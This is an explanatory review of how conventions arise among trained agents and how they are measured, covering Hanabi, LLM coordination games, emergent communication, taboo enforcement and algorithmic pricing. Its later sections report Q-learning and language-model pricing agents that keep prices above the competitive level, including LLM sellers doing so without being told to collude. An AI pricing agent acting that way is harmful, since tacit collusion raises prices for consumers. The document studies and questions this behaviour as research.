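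These games are small, and the method assumes that the group has already settled on an equilibrium, which people often haven't. In Hanabi, the best agent trained on the 1,858 available games, which contain about 120,000 moves, still scored below off-belief learning. The same method trained on the whole collection reached 22.59, about 1.5 points more than off-belief learning. Learning the group's convention therefore raises the score, but in a complex game it takes far more than 20 observations. An agent that interprets hints sensibly can get most of the score without knowing anything about the group.

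### When all the partners are related

Cross-play between runs of the same algorithm tests only whether the algorithm gives consistent results. Separate runs may share a bias that leads all of them to the same arbitrary choice, and cross-play can't reveal it. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Other-Play agents consistently learned to tell their partners which cards to play through rank hints. They scored 21.77 with each other but only 4.05 with a competent partner that had learned to use colour hints instead.

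Good cross-play, meaning high scores with agents from other training runs, is probably necessary for playing well with strangers, as Hu and colleagues argue, but it isn't sufficient. The self-play agent in the test with the board game club averaged 20.99 with agents from runs that differed only in their random starting values, but only 9.15 with people.

Even designers who agree on an algorithm will write different code. Wolski and colleagues tested whether such differences affect coordination by training 22 versions of Other-Play on Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. The versions differed in details such as the type of network and the learning-rate schedule. The researchers trained eight agents with each version, then discarded the 11 versions that played poorly with their own partners. The remaining agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version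 and 4.85 with partners from different versions, so the differences in code had no measurable effect.

This supports the usual practice of testing one program with several random starts. But the evidence comes from one game, one underlying learning algorithm and one method of zero-shot coordination, and a single team wrote all the versions. Independent teams might disagree about more than settings, and could, for example, give Other-Play different lists of symmetries.

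Language models have a similar problem, because copies of one model bring the same priors to every game. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave several models a written version of the game with the cat and the dog. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for cat, so two copies of it coordinated well, and a test with only Gemini agents would have made this code look reliable. But in one game with GPT-5.2 as Bob, Gemini used the code even though it recognised that the code was arbitrary, and GPT-5.2 decided that "light on" naturally meant dog.

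Using copies of the same model doesn't guarantee success either. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy. Instead, it behaved as if it and its copy shared a code, which they didn't, and switched the light on for both animals. Because the signal was the same for both, it gave Bob no information.

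More capable models weren't reliably better. Qwen3-14B, a small model, removed the barrier over 95% of the time, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always switched the light on. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the barrier more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Unlike the agents in the lever game, language models can use labels, which sometimes helps them coordinate. In one game, models wrote programs to play for them, and the programs scored almost perfectly by pairing letters and numbers in order. Agents without labels would have had to take a safer, lower reward. But labels also give agents more ways to disagree. In a lever game where one lever paid 1.01 and another had a big red arrow on it, some models chose the lever with the higher payoff and others chose the one with the arrow. Alphabetical order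 is no safer, because it can change with the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

Hayler and colleagues found that a short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions made models consistently remove the barrier, which improved their coordination at first meetings. In games where agents had time to form a convention as they played, the same instruction made them worse at learning from earlier interactions, and they kept taking the safe option.

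Cross-play also can't show whether agents follow a convention because their partners do. If every run of the F/J game ended on F, cross-play would average 100 points whether the agents would follow a partner to J or play F forever. Telling these two kinds of agents apart takes a newcomer that keeps playing J. Even a car trained on records of a group that drives on the left will stay on the left if the group changes sides, unless it can still adapt.

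## Measuring the conventions inside trained agents

Agents can score well together without sharing a convention. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, trained groups of ten small neural networks to tell each other which of ten photographs of faces they meant. The speaker sends one of 100 initially meaningless symbols, and the listener picks a photograph. If the listener picks the wrong one, it learns which was right. Each agent updates only its own network.

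Success is the share of rounds in which the listener picks the right photograph. Conventionality is the probability that two randomly chosen agents would send the same symbol for the same photograph in the same set of ten. If u(w) of the N agents would send symbol w, the conventionality for that set is

Σ u(w)[u(w) − 1] / [N(N − 1)]

where the sum runs over all the symbols that agents would send. Suppose seven of ten agents would send one symbol and the other three a second one. Conventionality is then (7 × 6 + 3 × 2)/90, or 53%. Success could still be 100%, because every listener might understand both symbols, just as many English speakers understand both "lorry" and "truck".

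| | Imitation weight | Success | Conventionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents speak and listen | 0 | 98.6% | 68.4% |
| All agents speak and listen | 0.2 | 97.4% | 82.7% |
| All agents speak and listen | 1 | 89.3% | 87.3% |
| Half only speak, half only listen | 0 | 88.5% | 13.8% |
| Half only speak, half only listen | 0.2 | 86.1% | 18.9% |
| Half only speak, half only listen | 1 | 76.6% | 33.8% |

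Agents can succeed often with little conventionality, and this is clearest when half of them only speak and half only listen. In an easier game with pairs of everyday images, such groups succeeded 97.9% of the time, although two speakers chose the same symbol for the same image only 1.6% of the time. The listeners learned all the speakers' different symbols. This depends on having more symbols than the speakers need. In the game with faces, conventionality in these groups was 80.5% when only ten symbols were available and 6.1% when there were 500.

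### How imitation helps and what it costs

A speaker in these experiments learns only from success, which makes it more likely to send the same symbol again. If two symbols both work for a face, the agents using each of them keep succeeding and have little reason to change. Imitation gives the listener a second thing to learn:

listener's loss = prediction loss + β × imitation loss

The prediction loss falls as the listener gives the right photograph a higher probability. The imitation loss is −log π(w), where π(w) is the probability that the listener would have sent the speaker's symbol w. Reducing it makes the listener more likely to use that symbol when it speaks, so popular symbols spread and rare synonyms disappear. With the weight β at 0.2, 36 symbols accounted for 95% of use, compared with 77 without imitation.

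Raising the weight to 1 increased conventionality by less than five percentage points and reduced success by eight. This is probably because the imitation loss ignores the reward, so listeners copy symbols that have just failed as well as symbols that worked. Toquebiau and colleagues also tried simpler speakers that ignored how well a symbol distinguished the chosen photograph from the others. When these agents imitated each other, they ended up using only one symbol and did no better than guessing, even though using the same symbol for everything would make conventionality perfect.

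Moderate imitation doesn't always lower success. In the game with pairs of images, it raised conventionality from 53.8% to 94.1%, and success rose slightly too. A shared language also helps newcomers. In a game about colours, a new listener needed about 10,000 interactions on average to learn the language of a group trained without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 when the imitation weight was 1. The success rate within the original group doesn't measure this advantage.

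Imitation doesn't make up for fixed roles. When half the agents only speak and half only listen, conventionality reaches 33.8% even with the imitation weight at 1, about half of what agents that take both roles reach with no imitation. An agent that takes both roles speaks and listens with the same network, so learning to understand a symbol also changes how it speaks. Most of the agreement therefore came from taking both roles and being rewarded for success, and imitation added to it. But conventionality measures only whether agents use the same symbol, so a regularity produced by imitation would score just as high.

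### The convention gap

In Hanabi, one can measure how much players read into a hint beyond its literal content. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, proposed to compare how often plays fail with how often they should fail if hints meant only what they say:

convention gap = mean literal failure probability − actual failure rate

Because the deck is known, a computer can calculate the literal failure probability exactly. In one example, a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and has a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 is playable. Eight possible cards remain after subtracting those in view, and three of them are playable (one red 2 and two blue 4s). The play therefore has a literal failure probability of 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made eight plays like this and only one failed, the actual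 failure rate would be 12.5% and the gap would be 50 percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has shown, and the partner's choices reveal nothing about the hidden cards beyond the choices' literal content. A partner that picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour or rank meets the last condition. In simulations with partners built to meet it, the gap over two million plays was −0.01 points.

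The table gives the gap for people and for agents trained at five levels of off-belief learning. Level 1 agents interpret hints literally, and agents at each further level infer more from them. The human figures come from 425 games on an online platform.

| Players | Mean literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
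| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |

The gap grows with each level mainly because the agents make plays that look riskier, and from level 2 on these plays rarely fail. A larger gap doesn't mean better play, since people have a larger gap than level 5 agents but score less, an average of 18.5 points a game against 24.2, and their plays fail about twice as often. Their gap is larger because the cards they play look even riskier.

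A positive gap doesn't prove that players share a convention, as both Fukushima and colleagues and Fukushima and Puphal point out, because a partner that simply prefers to hint at playable cards also produces one. In one simulation, a program that played whichever card its partner had just hinted reached a gap of 15.5 points with such a partner. Lewis's definition requires that each player would change its behaviour if the other did, but both programs followed fixed rules. The gap also doesn't show whether a player reads hints as instructions or has noticed a statistical pattern in a partner's hints. Fukushima and colleagues suggest swapping partners to tell these explanations apart.

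A gap of zero also does not prove that there is no convention. An agent that plays only cards it knows to be safe has a gap of zero no matter what its partner means by a hint. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel. When level 1 agents played with level 5 agents, their gap was −19.5 points on cards that no hint had pointed to and 2.5 points on cards that one hint had pointed to, but only 0.1 points overall.

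The size of the gap depends on the partner as well as the player. In an older collection of games between people and three AI agents, people played cards that looked about equally risky with each agent. People's plays failed 14.4% of the time, and their gap was 24.1 points, with an agent that chose its hints to suggest particular actions and read its partner's hints the same way. With an agent that didn't reason about intentions, 34.4% failed and the gap was 6.2 points. The difference also appeared among people who had played with both agents, so it wasn't only due to better players getting the first agent.

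Trained agents also do worse when a partner doesn't share their reading of hints. When level 5 agents played with each other, 0.8% of the cards they played immediately after a colour hint failed. When the hint came from a level 1 agent, 13.3% failed. These mixed pairs averaged 19.3 points, less than the 21.1 that two level 1 agents scored together.

### Where people and agents differ

Fukushima and Puphal break the gap down by situation to find which conventions produce it. At level 5, about three quarters of the gap comes from playing a card immediately after a colour hint points to it. The hint reveals nothing directly about the card's rank, so on a literal reading these plays should fail 41.1% of the time. They almost never do, so the agents seem to have learned that a colour hint marks a card as playable. The gap in this situation is about the same for people (40.9 points) as for the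 agents (40.3).

People and agents differ most after hints that point to one card and lead the player to play another. After a colour hint of this kind, the gap is 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5 agents. After a rank hint, it is 41.1 for people and 10.3 for the agents. Such plays make up about 4% of people's plays but only 0.5% of level 5 agents' plays.

The clearest cases are 193 plays in which a person received a colour hint about one card and immediately played another that no hint had pointed to. On a literal reading of the hints, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. The platform's players teach this convention as the "finesse". The person who gives the hint wants the partner to play a card other than the hinted one, and both know from the taught rules where in the hand that card sits. Off-belief learning may be badly suited to discovering this convention,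 because each level interprets hints as if the level below had given them. If no lower level uses a hint about one card to refer to another, the next level has no basis for interpreting hints that way.

The human results describe people who had been taught a system, as Fukushima and Puphal stress, and casual players might play quite differently. Even pairs with almost no recorded experience of each other had a gap of 22.1 points, so players seem to have most of their conventions before they play together. A second collection of games gave a similar gap, 27.6 points, and the same pattern of situations, but it came from the same community. The taught rules can still be conventions, because Lewis's definition concerns why people keep to a pattern and allows them to learn it in any way. But the comparison with the agents is uneven, since nobody taught the agents the finesse.

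Fukushima and Puphal also trained a network to imitate people, using 1,700 games from the second collection. Playing with a level 5 partner, this network matched the agents on the most common use of colour hints. But when it played the newest card in its hand and no hint had pointed to that card, 95.5% of its plays failed, and its gap was −32 points, compared with 48.8 for people. The network had learned that people sometimes play such cards, but it had not learned when they do so.

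An identical network trained to imitate level 5 agents kept most of their pattern, which suggests that the human conventions were lost because they are rare in the data. However, this network's partner shared its conventions, while the network imitating people was paired with a level 5 agent, which seldom uses hints to refer to other cards. A person might also have misread that agent. The experiment therefore shows that the imitator of people did badly with a level 5 agent, but not how much of the finesse it would have kept with a human partner. Imitation also improved with more data, and the stand-ins for human players described earlier learned from far more games.

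### Blocking conventions one at a time and together

If agents depend on a convention, preventing them from using it should lower their score. Fukushima and Puphal tested this on level 5 agents without retraining them. They sorted plays into categories by factors such as what hints had revealed about the card and how long ago. To block a category, they made an agent take its next-best action whenever its preferred action was a play in that category. The agents played the same 1,000 decks with and without each block.

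Blocking a common type of play disrupts the game even if the play has nothing to do with a convention. The researchers therefore also blocked plays at random, with the same average number of blocks per game. The difference between the two drops in score is the part due to losing that particular category. For example, the category that contributed most to the gap made up 12.6% of plays and had a gap of 57 percentage points. Blocking it lowered the score by 0.39 points a game, while random blocks at the same rate lowered it by 0.27. Only 0.12 points were therefore specific to the category, and that difference could have been chance.

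| What the agents could not do | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Make plays in the largest category | −0.39 |
| Make plays in each of eight categories, blocked separately (sum of the costs) | −0.77 |
| Make plays in the same eight categories, blocked together | −1.84 |
| Play a card immediately after a colour hint about it | −2.03 |
| Play any card known only by its colour | −5.77 |

Blocking all eight categories together lost more than twice as many points as the sum of the losses from blocking each one separately. Fukushima and Puphal attribute this to rerouting, in which agents blocked in one situation use the same information in another. When the agents couldn't play a card immediately after a colour hint, many of them waited until their next turn to play it. The share of plays on cards hinted earlier rose from 34% to 66%, and the gap on these plays rose from 6.4 to 17.5 percentage points.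 The agents still treated the colour hint as a sign that the card was playable, and lost points mainly because of the delay.

This kind of redundancy makes the coordination harder to break than a list of situations would suggest. It also makes single tests misleading, because blocking only the largest category has a small effect, which might suggest that the agents hardly depended on reading extra meaning into hints. Preventing them from ever playing cards known only by colour, which also blocked the delayed route, cut the gap to 3.5 percentage points and lowered the score by almost six points a game.

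However, the categories aren't necessarily separate conventions. Playing a card now because of a colour hint and playing it next turn for the same reason are two ways of acting on one rule. The experiment shows that the agents act on this rule in several ways, but not that they have several rules that could replace each other.

The joint result is also somewhat uncertain, because blocking many plays might be disproportionately disruptive whatever they mean. The random blocks never intervened as often as the joint block, so Fukushima and Puphal had to extrapolate to estimate that 0.81 of the 1.84 points were specific to the chosen categories. The losses would probably also be smaller if the agents could retrain under the restriction.

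A category's contribution to the gap doesn't reliably predict how much it helps the score. Blocking the sixth-largest category slightly improved the score, and a follow-up on new decks was inconclusive. Agents can therefore habitually read extra meaning into a hint without measurably benefiting from it. The habit may persist because training produced it and nothing has since removed it.

### Separating the task from the partner

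The convention gap needs an exact calculation of what hints literally mean, which few tasks allow. Another approach builds the distinction into the agent. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, divided an agent's network into one module for the task and a separate module for each partner. The agent's policy with partner i combines the two:

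πᵢ(a | s) ∝ g(a | s) × hᵢ(a | z)

Here g is the task module's probability for action a in situation s, hᵢ is the probability from the module for partner i, and z is a summary of the situation that the task module passes on. In principle, the agent can keep the task module when it meets a new partner, and the partner module when it starts a new task with the same partner.

Dividing the network isn't enough to separate skill from convention. In the F/J game, the task module could favour F and the module for a partner that plays J could cancel this out, and the agent would still play perfectly. Shih and colleagues therefore penalise the task module for departing from the agent's average policy across all its training partners. If half the partners always play F and half always play J, the average is 50% for each letter, so the penalty pushes the task module towards equal probabilities and the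 partner modules determine which letter the agent plays. If only F earned a reward, the agent would play F with every partner and the task module would learn to favour F.

The method assumes that partners carry their conventions from one task to another, and a study of 23 pairs of people supports this. Each pair chose among four options and scored if both picked the same good one. Some situations had two equally good options, so the pair had to settle on one. After five attempts, the pairs moved to a new task. When the same two options were still good, pairs could repeat their earlier choice, and they matched on the first try more often than when two different options were good.

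In experiments with software partners, agents trained with the penalty generally adapted to new partners faster than agents with a single shared network or with separate modules but no penalty. The tasks were a version of the same choice game, a block-placing game, and a one-colour form of Hanabi. In the first two, agents trained with the penalty also did better with familiar partners on a changed task, though the researchers had designed those partners to keep their conventions.

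What the task module learns depends on the training partners. If every partner played F, the average policy would be F, and the module would store F as though the rules required it. A bias common to all the partners would therefore look like part of the task, a weakness cross-play shares. The convention gap can detect a reading of hints that all agents share, because it compares plays with the literal content of hints rather than with other agents' behaviour. Unlike the gap, the modules show which of its choices an agent should reconsider when it meets a new partner.

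*Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) describes an agent with two layers. The upper layer tracks how the partner behaves over time and chooses a skill, and the lower layer carries it out step by step. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention as a set of strategies that work well together, and finds these sets by dividing up a population of trained agents. It then trains a new agent with partners that can each follow only some of the conventions. Some of these partners can adapt, so the new agent has to find out whether its partner will change, and then either lead it to a better convention or follow the one it already uses.

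## What holds a pattern in place when interests conflict

Agents in a pure matching game have no reason to leave a pattern that works, so we learn little about why they keep to it by watching them. When an agent keeps to a pattern despite preferring another outcome, something must be holding it there, and experimenters can look for the cause.

Suppose matching on F earns one agent 2 points and the other 1, matching on J earns them 1 and 2, and a mismatch earns nothing. Game theorists call this game Bach or Stravinsky, after two friends who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If the pair has settled on J, the agent that prefers F still loses a point by switching alone. But it has less reason to stay than in the F/J game, because J is the better choice for it only if its partner picks J more than two-thirds of the time. If it earned 5 points for a match on F, that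 threshold would rise to five-sixths.

The conflict is worse for two sellers that both charge a high price, because either one can earn more by undercutting the other. Wanting to match each other therefore won't keep their prices high. Prices stay high only if the threat of punishment deters undercutting or the sellers fail to learn that it is profitable.

### Giving up a favourite colour

Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) studied the milder kind of conflict with 24 reinforcement learners in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*. The agents learned independently and were "model-free", meaning they adjusted to how well past actions had turned out and didn't plan ahead.

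The agents move around a grid of 685 berry plants, divided equally among five colours at the start of each episode. An agent earns 2 points for eating a ripe berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for eating a ripe berry of any other colour. Agents can also spend time changing the colour of unripe berries. Berries ripen much faster when many others share their colour, so everyone eats the most when the whole field is one colour. Köster and colleagues prove that a field of any single colour is an equilibrium unless some agent's taste for another colour is very strong.

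When four groups of six agents preferred different colours, they kept replanting each other's berries and earned little. In a longer run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4, the field gradually turned red, the colour the largest group preferred, although that group made up less than half the population. Each group planted its own colour at first. Then the agents that preferred blue learned to plant red, and later so did those that preferred yellow. A large leading group seemed to be necessary for a population to settle on one colour, but some populations that had one stayed divided.

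A strong preference could make up for small numbers. In one experiment, 16 agents preferred one colour and eight preferred another. When the smaller group earned enough extra points for its favourite, it shifted the field towards that colour. Groups in which everyone earned 3 points for the favourite colour did better than groups in which the reward varied from 2 to 5. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a few especially keen members would help a group by leading the others.

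With four equal groups, making one colour brighter was enough to make it win. The agents' visual networks respond more strongly to bright objects, so all the agents shared a prior towards that colour. The left side of the screen may have had a similar effect on the people in Guala's experiment.

Köster and colleagues measure how conventional a population is by how far the field departs from the agents' tastes. If the groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 had each pursued its preferred colour, about 46% of the berries would have been red. A higher share shows that some agents gave up their preferred colour, but it doesn't show why. Bright berries also move the field away from the agents' tastes, and the measure doesn't distinguish agents that follow each other from agents that all respond to the same brightness.

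### Whether a habit can be conditional

The agents that preferred blue gave it up after others had begun planting red, as agents with a conditional preference would, but they did so gradually, over many episodes of training. Köster and colleagues tested whether agents could also switch quickly. They trained 12 networks, of which five preferred red, three blue, two green and two yellow, and drew 24 players from them at random for each episode, allowing repeats. The number of players who preferred red varied between episodes, so the agents could have learned to back whichever colour suited the current group, but they did not.

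This result fits the researchers' view that the agents act from habit, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If everyone else keeps planting the usual colour, an agent that follows the others will plant it too, even in an episode where most players would prefer another. A more direct test would put one trained agent, with learning switched off, among agents that plant a different colour.

Whether the habit counts as a conditional preference depends on whether the agent is taken to be the network during training or the network with its weights frozen. A network that is still learning stops planting blue when other agents' planting makes blue unrewarding, and would presumably have stopped planting red in the opposite case. This satisfies Lewis's condition, though slowly. With its weights frozen, the same network may plant red whatever the others do. Its habit formed in response to other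 agents, but that response ended with training. An agent deployed with fixed weights could therefore follow a pattern that began as a convention and have no means of leaving it.

### Rules with no direct use

Agents may also keep to a pattern because others punish them for leaving it, but punishment doesn't always help. In the berry game, agents could zap each other out of play for 200 steps, and the field came closer to a single colour when the researchers disabled zapping. Agents could zap anyone for any reason, so the penalty wasn't tied to planting the wrong colour.

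*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that groups can enforce their useful rules more reliably if they also have useless ones. The paper calls a rule "silly" if following it gives nobody else a direct material benefit. Among the Awá people of Brazil, for example, men keep their arrows warm in smoke and use only dark feathers. One man who makes longer arrows with bright feathers is mocked and doesn't socialise with the village. A speed limit, by contrast, is an important rule, because other people are safer when a driver obeys it.

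In their model, members of a group meet in random pairs. One is the potential victim of a rule violation and the other is a bystander, who either always punishes violations or never does. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses. Punishers lose a small amount in every meeting by signalling that they punish. Members can leave at any time for a payoff of zero, so staying is worthwhile only if punishers outnumber non-punishers by enough to offset any loss from signalling.

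Silly rules help because they give members more chances to see whether others are punishers. Suppose a member's belief is equivalent to having seen 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, an estimate of 60% punishers. Meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate to 1.2/3, or 40%, and the member may leave. If nine-tenths of the rules are silly, the member has about ten meetings for every one that involves an important rule. After meeting six punishers and four non-punishers, its estimate is 7.2/12, which is still 60%.

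Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 agents with these uncertain beliefs. When 60% of members were punishers and agents lost few points by signalling, about three quarters of the groups in which 90% of the rules were silly survived for 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40% of members were punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which was also an advantage because agents were then losing points by staying.

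The benefit disappears if signalling lowers payoffs too much or members already know what the others are like. If signalling lowers a punisher's payoff by 0.02 a meeting, a punisher in a group where 90% of the rules are silly loses 0.2 for every important meeting. If 60% of members are punishers, it gains only 0.1 on average from that meeting, since it is the victim half the time. In the simulations, well-informed groups with many silly rules quickly collapsed when signalling lowered payoffs by this much.

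### Learning to enforce a taboo

Each member of these simulated groups is a punisher or a non-punisher from the start, so none of them learns to punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether a useless rule could help agents that had to learn both to punish and to obey (*Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, 2021).

Each population had 12 learners, and eight of them played in each episode. A berry was worth 4 points, but one kind was poisonous and, after a delay of 100 steps, reduced the value of later berries to 1 point. The delay made it hard to learn which berry was responsible. Agents could also fire a punishing beam, which normally took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

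The researchers compared three sets of rules. In the first, no berry was taboo. In the second, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent with a colour that only others could see, and agents earned 15 points for punishing a marked agent instead of losing 20. The third also applied this rule to a harmless berry.

Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. With one, they first became better at punishing marked agents and then began to avoid the berry. An agent loses 35 points when punished and earns 4 for eating a berry, so avoiding a taboo berry is worthwhile if the chance of punishment is above about 11%, even ignoring the effects of the poison.

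Adding the harmless taboo gave agents more violations to practise punishing. They later spent less time poisoned and ate fewer taboo berries in total, although there were twice as many kinds to avoid. But every punishment reduced the group's total reward by 20 points, and adding the harmless taboo raised that total only in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations under each set of rules. The gain was clearly significant only in the third and fourth periods.

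The proposed explanation is that agents can chase and punish a marked agent in the same way whichever berry it ate, but must recognise the particular berry to avoid a taboo. Populations that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later, which supports this explanation. The correlation was strong with one taboo (−0.79) but weaker with two (−0.50), where it narrowly missed significance.

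Punishment by other agents taught the trained agents to avoid taboo berries, and the avoidance continued when no one was nearby to punish them. When the researchers put single agents in an empty room with one berry and switched off learning, those trained with both taboos were slow to eat even the harmless taboo berry. But the agents had never been in an empty room before, so they may have behaved as if others were close by.

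The harmless taboo was arbitrary, but the researchers chose which berries were taboo and rewarded agents for punishing violations. An agent therefore had reason to punish a marked agent whether or not others did. Only obedience depended on what other agents did, and the experiment can't show whether learners would develop a threat of punishment without a built-in reward.

### Forcing a seller to cut its price

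Economists have looked for such threats in pricing algorithms. Suppose two sellers face the payoffs of Guala's cheating game, where cheating means cutting the price. Each earns 2 points per period if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low price. If only one cuts its price, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing.

High prices can last if sellers punish each other for cutting them. Under a rule called the grim trigger, a seller charges the high price until the other cuts, and then charges the low price forever. A seller who cuts gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later period. If a seller values a point in the next period at δ points now, the total loss is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 1 when δ is at least one half. Sellers this patient have no reason to cut. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a more forgiving rule that Q-learning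 can reach, under which sellers punish a cut for one period and then return to the high price. In this example, one period of low prices would at most cancel the gain from cutting, so the punishment would need to be longer or harsher.

In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and his co-authors reported that pairs of Q-learning sellers set prices well above the competitive level. To find out why, they forced one seller, after training, to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and then both prices climbed back. Calvano and his co-authors interpreted this as a learned reward-punishment scheme.

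Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of sellers. Each seller chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period, which gives 225 possible situations. On a scale from 0 at the competitive price (about 1.47) to 1 at the price that would maximise joint profit (about 1.93), trained pairs averaged 0.67. The researchers then froze the sellers' strategies and ran further tests.

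| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price for one period | The rival cut its price in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs, and both prices recovered in 1,006 |
| Force one seller to raise its price instead | The rival cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| Pair sellers from different training runs | Prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on the scale |
| Pair each seller with a program that plays the grim trigger | 77% of sellers undercut it within four periods |
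| Calculate the most profitable strategy against each seller's partner | The seller could raise its profit by 17.5% on average |

The first result confirms the original finding. In 92% of pairs, the seller lost more to retaliation in later periods than it gained from the forced cut.

But the return to high prices is weak evidence of a scheme designed to punish. Once two strategies are frozen, the last pair of prices determines the next, so one can trace where each of the 225 possible price pairs leads. For 89% of strategy pairs, every starting point led back to the same price or cycle of prices. Such strategies recover from any disturbance, whatever its cause. Even pairs with random strategies returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though more slowly.

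The response to a forced price increase is harder to interpret. A seller that punished only undercutting would have no reason to punish a higher price, but punishing every departure from the usual price can still be an equilibrium. The failure with new partners is also inconclusive, because two sellers could each have a working punishment scheme that the other's behaviour keeps triggering.

The last row of the table is the best evidence. The forced cut lasts one period, after which the seller goes back to its old strategy. A seller that planned around its partner's reactions could usually do better by leaving the pattern in another way. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one seller could have gained by changing its strategy, so those pairs weren't in equilibrium. In five more pairs, trained until their behaviour was stable as in the original study, the average available gain was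 smaller but still 10.4%.

### High prices from unfinished learning

Sellers that use Q-learning may keep a strategy even when another would earn them more. They experiment less over time and update only the estimate for the price they just charged, so they may never discover the better strategy. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls this incomplete learning and derives conditions under which it can keep prices high indefinitely.

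Several economists favour this explanation. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied learners that ignore future profits. Prices fell to the competitive level when the learners updated their estimates for every price, including those they hadn't charged. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites this as evidence that the high prices come from how Q-learning updates. Hansen and colleagues obtained high prices from simpler algorithms that couldn't punish a rival. Banchio and Mantegazza showed that two learners' errors can become correlated and keep prices up without any threat. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also reports a study in which Q-learners that experimented enough didn't collude.

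Calvano and his co-authors defended their interpretation in a later paper, which distinguishes genuine collusion from high prices caused by poor learning. They point to the retaliation, and to evidence that the outcome depends on how much the sellers value future profits, as it should if the threat of punishment sustains high prices. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained sellers with a more advanced method that allows any price instead of a fixed list. In 36% of simulations, the sellers learned punishments that made one-period deviations unprofitable. Frick concludes that the high prices in these runs are mutual best responses. But 92% of the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested also made a one-period cut unprofitable, and in nearly all of those pairs a seller could still have earned more by changing its strategy. To confirm Frick's conclusion,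 the sellers would have to pass the stricter test, which checks whether any change of strategy would be more profitable.

For ordinary Q-learners, the evidence now favours unfinished learning as the explanation for high prices. Their retaliation discourages a brief price cut, but it doesn't remove the incentive to deviate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the high price as a convention that the pair keeps. The price is specific to the pair, but it doesn't meet Lewis's condition for a convention, because at least one seller in almost every pair would do better with another strategy.

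### Sellers that run on language models

Language models can set prices without the long training that Q-learners need. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the main question as whether and how these models reach high prices without instructions to collude. Sara Fish and colleagues found that they can do so in markets where the sellers' products differ.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested language model agents in a harsher market, where the cheaper seller makes every sale and the competitive price is close to cost. When agents competed against copies of themselves, the outcome depended on how the researchers deployed the model. Agents that saw both sellers' full price history and set a new price every period kept prices high. Other agents saw summaries of past results and chose probabilities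 for a range of prices, which they updated only every 25 or 50 periods. These agents moved towards the competitive price.

The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Bichler and colleagues suggest that a visible history makes it easy to maintain a shared high price, while agents working from summaries shift towards lower prices after each failed high price. Whatever the explanation, the same kind of model can sustain high prices or lose them depending on the information it receives.

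In mixed markets, an agent that named a single price set a high one, and an agent that chose the probability of charging each price learned to charge slightly less and take the sales. The first agent sometimes cut its price briefly to win customers, then raised it again. Both prices could stay above cost even though the sellers kept undercutting each other. High prices therefore don't require sellers to agree on a price or stop undercutting each other.

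Bichler and colleagues also ran markets without language models, and most ended near the competitive price. An exception was an algorithm called UCB, which favours prices whose profits are still uncertain. Two copies of it stayed close to the highest price allowed, although each learned only from its own profits and had no rule for punishing a rival. This is further evidence that a high price alone doesn't show that a threat of punishment is keeping it high.

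When a threat does sustain high prices, differences between sellers should weaken it. Using a model of repeated pricing, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that one impatient seller can be enough to end the arrangement. In the grim-trigger example, a seller with δ at 0.9 would keep to the high price, but a partner with δ at 0.4 would cut its price because it values all the later losses at only 0.67 points. The paper also predicts that sellers must be more patient to keep prices high if one has poorer market data, since that seller can't reliably detect a price cut and so can't credibly threaten to punish it.

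### Runs on an investment fund

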